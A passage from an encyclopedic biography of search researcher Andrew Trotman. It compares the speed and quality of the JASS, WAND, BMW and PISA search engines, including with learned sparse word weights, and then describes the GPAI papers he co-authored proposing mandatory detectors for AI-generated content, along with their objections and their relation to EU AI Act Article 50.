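| Gov2 | 25 million | 42 / 23 | 31 / 17 | 35 / 20 |
| ClueWeb09 | 50 million | 191 / 74 | 166 / 61 | 171 / 118 |
| ClueWeb12 | 52 million | 211 / 114 | 210 / 108 | 222 / 149 |

On the two larger collections, JASS had a clearly higher median query time than WAND and BMW but nearly the same mean, because a few very slow queries raised the means for the other two. The slowest query, "the interpretation of dream", took BMW almost 50 seconds when it had to find only ten results. BMW's median time in that test was under a tenth of a second.

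On a larger set of 5,764 queries on ClueWeb12, JASS averaged 621 milliseconds, compared with 210 for BMW and 137 for WAND. Its slowest query took 4.9 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for WAND's slowest. The paper's conclusion that JASS is slightly slower but much more predictable therefore understates the difference in speed. The case for JASS is stronger when it can stop early. Its 10% rule limited how long the slowest queries took, while the approximate versions of WAND and BMW still had very slow ones.

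JASS also processed about 470 times as many postings as BMW on the larger query set, but took only 1.3 to 3 times as long on average, depending on the number of results. Modern processors are very fast at predictable work because they can load the next data in advance. Skipping postings makes the next step harder to predict, so BMW loses much of the time it saves.

### Learned word weights

These tests used BM25 scores. By 2021 researchers were training neural networks to assign weights to words, and some of these models also added related words to documents and queries. The result is still a list of weighted words, so it fits in an inverted index.

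Mackenzie, Trotman and Lin (2021) tested four such models on 8.8 million short passages and 6,980 queries in *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations*. For document-at-a-time search they used PISA, a fast research engine. Quality is the average across queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or zero if there is none in the top ten. Times are in milliseconds and exclude the neural network's processing of the query.

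| Weights | Quality | PISA | JASS, all postings | JASS, 1 million postings | Quality at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 0.186 |
| DeepImpact | 0.326 | 19 | 39 | 13 | 0.319 |
| uniCOIL-T5 | 0.352 | 37 | 147 | 15 | 0.338 |
| uniCOIL-TILDE | 0.350 | 28 | 84 | 15 | 0.338 |
| SPLADEv2 | 0.369 | 220 | 314 | 15 | 0.324 |

SPLADEv2 nearly doubled the quality of BM25, but PISA took about 27 times as long to run it. One reason is that SPLADEv2 expands an average query to 25 different terms. Many terms can then add to a document's score, so an engine can rarely rule the document out in advance. With SPLADEv2's weights, the skipping methods WAND and BMW took 619 and 681 milliseconds, longer than the 553 milliseconds needed to score every matching document. PISA took 220 milliseconds using a third skipping method, MaxScore.

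Some of the weights are also odd. For the query "androgen receptor define", SPLADEv2 added "hormone" with a weight of 179, which makes sense. But it also added a comma with a weight of 68, more than the 59 it gave to "define".

Mackenzie and colleagues concluded that the new weights harmed document-at-a-time search more than score-at-a-time search. For exact results, their timings support this only for SPLADEv2. With the other three models, JASS slowed by a larger factor than PISA. JASS was also slower than PISA at producing exact results with every kind of weight. The "revenge of score-at-a-time" in the paper's full title depends on accepting approximate results. With a limit of five million postings, JASS answered SPLADEv2 queries in 52 milliseconds, about a quarter of PISA's time, for a 3% loss of quality. At one million postings the loss was 12%, and SPLADEv2's results were worse than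 those of either version of uniCOIL.

Document-at-a-time engines could soon stop early too. *Anytime Ranking on Document-Ordered Indexes* (Mackenzie, Petri and Moffat, 2021) divided the index into clusters of similar documents and searched the most promising clusters first. Mackenzie, Trotman and Lin added this technique to PISA in a journal paper on speeding up both methods (dated 2022, final version 2023). The technique reduced PISA's time for SPLADEv2 from 220 to 156 milliseconds.

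They also made JASS faster. JASS usually stores each document's total score in 16 bits, but the learned weights could push a total past 65,535, the 16-bit maximum, so JASS had needed slower 32-bit totals. The new version scales down the scores for each query to fit 16 bits. This and two smaller changes cut the SPLADEv2 time from 314 to 217 milliseconds with no loss of quality. With early stopping allowed, PISA was usually the better choice for ten results and JASS for a thousand.

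Harlan and colleagues' 2026 study compared the current version of JASS with IOQP, a newer score-at-a-time engine. The two engines rounded scores differently, which mattered more than expected. For the query "New Fuel Sources", the document JASS ranked first came tenth in IOQP. Once both used the same rounded scores, IOQP was faster on the 8.8 million passages. Most of that lead disappeared when JASS switched its compression back to QMX or to SIMD BP-128, and on a server processor JASS was faster overall.

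For learned weights, though, both engines have fallen behind. Harlan and colleagues note that Seismic and Block-Max Pruning, two newer systems designed for learned weights, outperform IOQP. Seismic gives only approximate results.

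## From search research to AI regulation, 2011 to 2026

Trotman probably came to AI regulation through colleagues at Otago. One was Alistair Knott, a researcher in AI and computational linguistics who later moved to Victoria University of Wellington. He and Trotman co-authored the 2011 paper on Wikipedia links, *Click Log Based Evaluation of Link Discovery*.

The other was David Eyers, who works in the same school of computing as Trotman. According to the University of Otago's publication list, they first published together in 2012, on sustainable cloud computing, and in 2015 on faster indexing for search engines. Between 2019 and 2022 Trotman also wrote papers on language processing, at least three of them with Eyers, including work on programs that find the target of a sarcastic remark. Some of the papers used the language model BERT, so Trotman had experience with language models before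 ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Judging by their titles, none was about telling AI-written text from human writing.

Knott later co-led a social media project at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) with Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa. The detection proposal first appeared in the project's July 2023 report, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, by Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues. Eight of the 16 authors were GPAI experts and eight were "invited specialists", among them Trotman, Eyers and Yoshua Bengio. The report does not identify who invited the specialists. Knott is the most likely person, since he co-led the project and had already published with Trotman.

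### The 2023 proposal

In October 2023, 12 of the 16 published a revised version, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, in a journal (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023). They proposed a law for any organisation that develops a foundation model for public use. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, are general-purpose AI models trained on broad data. Before releasing its model, the organisation would have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect the model's output. After the release, anyone could use the detector for free to check whether the model had produced all or part of a text or image.

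The July version covered only models that advanced the state of the art. The October version is broader but excludes simple tools such as spell checkers and models whose output stays inside a client company. Companies that build products on someone else's model would also have no duty, because the detector for the underlying model would work on their output too, and this keeps the number of regulated organisations small. The paper leaves open whether the rule should apply to models already in use.

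Knott and colleagues put the duty on the developer because a program that judges a text only by how it reads becomes less accurate as AI writing gets closer to human writing. They concluded that detection would stay reliable only if developers designed their models to support it. They later acknowledged some exceptions, including very reliable outside detectors for images from one generator, Stable Diffusion, but outside detectors depend on flaws that the next model may not have.

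The authors also changed their main argument for detection. In July they relied partly on a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced something, but in October they relied on particular needs. They compared the rule to food labelling, where consumers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but their need justifies a rule for some products. Similarly, a teacher needs to know how much a student has learned, and a patient may need to know how carefully a doctor has checked a piece of advice. This argument is easier to defend because it does not depend on everyone having a right to know the origin of everything they read.

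### Searching a log

The proposed law would not prescribe a detection method. One option is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the output that a detector can look for. Another is logging, where the detector searches the developer's private record of everything the model has generated. Knott and colleagues thought logging deserved more attention, and described a logging-based detector as essentially an information retrieval device.

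Suppose a student hands in two sentences: "We visited Dunedin in May. The royal albatross nests on a headland near the city." A simple detector could split them into overlapping three-word sequences, three from the first sentence and eight from the second, and look up each sequence in an inverted index of the log.

| Text in the log | Matches with sentence 1 | Matches with sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
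| The royal albatross nests on a headland near the city | 0 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
| The royal albatross is a large seabird | 0 of 3 | 1 of 8 |
| The king visited Dunedin in May | 2 of 3 | 0 of 8 |

The second sentence matches a log entry completely, so the detector would highlight it. The student wrote the first sentence, but it shares two of its three sequences with an unrelated entry. A very large log would produce many such coincidences. Knott and colleagues suggested that the tool could give no verdict on very short texts. For longer texts, it would mark individual passages and give a probability with a margin of error.

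The method comes from a 2023 paper by Krishna and colleagues, which Knott and colleagues cited as evidence that logging works better than watermarking on paraphrased text. A detector for paraphrased text has to rank the logged texts by their similarity to the text being checked, as a search engine ranks documents, because it can't rely on exact sequences like those in the example.

More recent figures are for other methods. In *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, a 2025 post on the OECD's AI website, the GPAI group reported that Google DeepMind's text watermark had reached detection rates as high as 95%. The group's 2024 paper cites a newspaper report that an internal OpenAI tool was 99.9% effective on long enough texts. Neither figure includes a false alarm rate, so how reliable either tool would be in use is hard to tell.

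A log of everything a popular model writes would be enormous, and the detector would have to search it quickly and cheaply. Trotman's work on compression and fast search is directly relevant to this problem, but the two journal papers do not cite it or estimate the log's size.

### Objections

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 20 essays out of 1,000 are AI-written, it correctly flags 19 and wrongly flags about 10, so about a third of the accusations are false. Knott and colleagues responded to this problem by proposing that regulators set the acceptable error rates when they interpret the law, because the technology will change, and that testers use texts the detector has not seen before. In 2024 they added that the priority should be to avoid false accusations, and that these should not fall more heavily on some demographic groups.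 They also suggested that a teacher could ask the student about a flagged essay. They never proposed an acceptable error rate, although the rule depends on the word "reliable".

The authors thought companies could fund free detectors with advertising, and smaller companies could build on open-source tools. They also thought governments might fund research or pay some of the costs. They considered the burden of having no detector, such as the extra time teachers spend checking work, but gave no figures for this burden or for the cost of detectors. The same newspaper report contains a better argument for a general rule. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it supported detection and a rival did not, so a company that acts alone may lose customers.

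A log of chatbot answers would raise privacy concerns because people ask for help with medical questions, legal problems and personal letters. The authors specified that the log would be private, but not how long a company could keep it, who could read it or whether users could have their texts deleted. The 2024 paper discusses anonymity, but for a separate scheme in which people prove that they wrote something themselves. It also proposes that companies use a user's prompt history to decide whether a text counts as AI-generated. This would help someone who only asked for a draft to be tidied up, but the company would have to examine even more of the conversation.

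Once people can download an open-source model, they can remove the code that supports detection. Knott and colleagues replied that most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones, whose licences could require users to keep that code, and that models with many users would attract regulators' attention. They conceded that small groups and state-backed actors would be harder to find. Developers also can't log what a model generates on somebody else's computer. By 2024 Knott and colleagues wanted regulation to prevent the open release of new "frontier" models, the most capable ones. That would help detection, but it is a far larger restriction than the original proposal and would also affect people who want to study or adapt these models.

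### Duties for media and search companies

A detector does little good if nobody uses it. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) assumed that reliable detectors would become available and asked who should have to use them. They expected schools and many businesses to do so voluntarily, to protect their reputations. They made separate recommendations for three kinds of company:

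| | Checking | What to do with AI content | Role of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and broadcasters | A moral duty to check everything they publish | Publish it if the editor chooses, with a label | Lawmakers should consider a rule |
| Social media companies | Check all posts | Label it, remove coordinated groups of accounts, and limit the spread of mass-produced posts | Checking should be compulsory |
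| Web search companies | Look for AI-generated sites | Label or demote the sites, and leave out those with large amounts of undeclared AI content | Regulators should monitor whether competition is enough |

Social media companies face the strictest rule because they have the least reason to check. US law generally does not hold them responsible for what their users post, and more posts can mean more advertising. The authors also suggested letting users opt out of AI content and having social media and search companies publish figures on how much they find.

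For newspapers, the recommendation goes further than the EU AI Act, which appears to waive its disclosure rule for AI-generated text if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Knott and colleagues wanted a label even then, because a reviewer with a lot of AI text to check may not read it closely.

Labelling and demoting posts may restrict free expression. Knott and colleagues answered that someone who posts a text written entirely by AI has not expressed anything in it, so limiting its spread may not infringe that person's rights. This argument is weak where people choose a text because they agree with it, since sharing a chatbot's text can be a form of expression, just as sharing another person's article can. Knott and colleagues allowed for degrees of human involvement in both making and posting a text, and meant their strongest measures for cases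 with little or none.

### Influence on the law

Knott and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their proposal had been influential in shaping new rules in the EU and the US. The group's 2025 post makes a stronger claim, that the AI Act incorporated its argument in Article 50(2). The two texts compare as follows:

| | October 2023 proposal | Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The developer of the foundation model | The provider of the AI system |
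| When | Before public release | No separate test before release |
| What is required | A reliable detector | Output that is marked in machine-readable form and detectable |
| Public access | A free tool for everyone | No public tool required |
| Limits | Reliable against current attempts at evasion | As far as technically feasible, taking cost into account |

The proposal and Article 50 of the EU AI Act both put the main duty on the company behind the AI, and both cover text as well as images. But Article 50 leaves out two central parts of the proposal, the demonstration before release and the free public detector. It also differs on logging. Recital 133, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists logging as a possible technique, but Article 50 requires output to be marked as well as detectable. A log leaves the text unmarked, so on a plain reading logging alone would not be enough. In the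 version of the Act adopted in 2024, Article 50 was to apply from August 2026.

The dates also make the claim of influence hard to judge. The European Parliament adopted an amendment on transparency about AI-generated content on 14 June 2023, before the GPAI report came out in July. In October the authors described this amendment as referring to their proposal, which could be true only if officials had seen or heard of it before publication. They did have contact with officials, and thanked a group at the European Commission for useful discussions. But similar ideas were already circulating. China had passed a law in 2022 requiring providers to mark AI-generated content, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for watermarking earlier in 2023. The authors may well have had some influence, but their own statements are the main evidence for it.

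In the US, Bengio and Stuart Russell testified at a Senate hearing on AI in 2023, where detection was a major topic. President Biden then issued an executive order in October 2023 calling for a report and guidance on detecting and labelling AI content. The order did not require companies to provide detectors, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Trotman's own part

Trotman's name is on all three documents, but none of them records who wrote which part. Although the passages on logging are closest to his expertise, they can't safely be credited to him, because the idea came from Krishna and colleagues, and another co-author, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, is also a well-known search researcher. In his slides for *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content*, Knott attributed the argument to "our group at GPAI".

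The affiliations suggest that Trotman was less involved by 2024. The October 2023 paper includes a note that its authors took part in the GPAI project. In the 2024 paper, 15 of the 17 authors, including Eyers, list the project as an affiliation, but Trotman and Paul Teal do not. A *Correction* (2024) appeared that December, but Trotman's entry is the same in the corrected version as in an August proof. Teal had the GPAI affiliation in the proof but lost it later. Trotman may have left the project or never formally joined it, and the papers do not show which.

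Trotman's publication list has no solo work on AI regulation, so it is risky to assume that he favours every measure in the joint papers. He has spent much of his career building and promoting open-source search engines, while the 2024 paper recommends banning the open release of frontier AI models. The two positions are compatible, since a search engine carries different risks, but he does not appear to have published his own view on such a ban.

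### Publications since 2024

Trotman's known publications from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about search, and none is about AI regulation. He was one of three program chairs of the 2025 SIGIR conference in Padua, according to ACM SIGIR (2026). He also co-wrote a report on a workshop about information retrieval and climate impact.

He also continued to help run SIGIR's e-commerce workshops. He and his colleagues planned discussions on how to evaluate large language models and how ordinary and sponsored search results affect each other (Kim, King and colleagues, 2025). He co-edited the *Proceedings of the ACM SIGIR Workshop on eCommerce 2026* with Alvarez, Chichani and colleagues (2026). Outside his work on search engines, he published a study that year on why handwriting is less clear with the nondominant hand.
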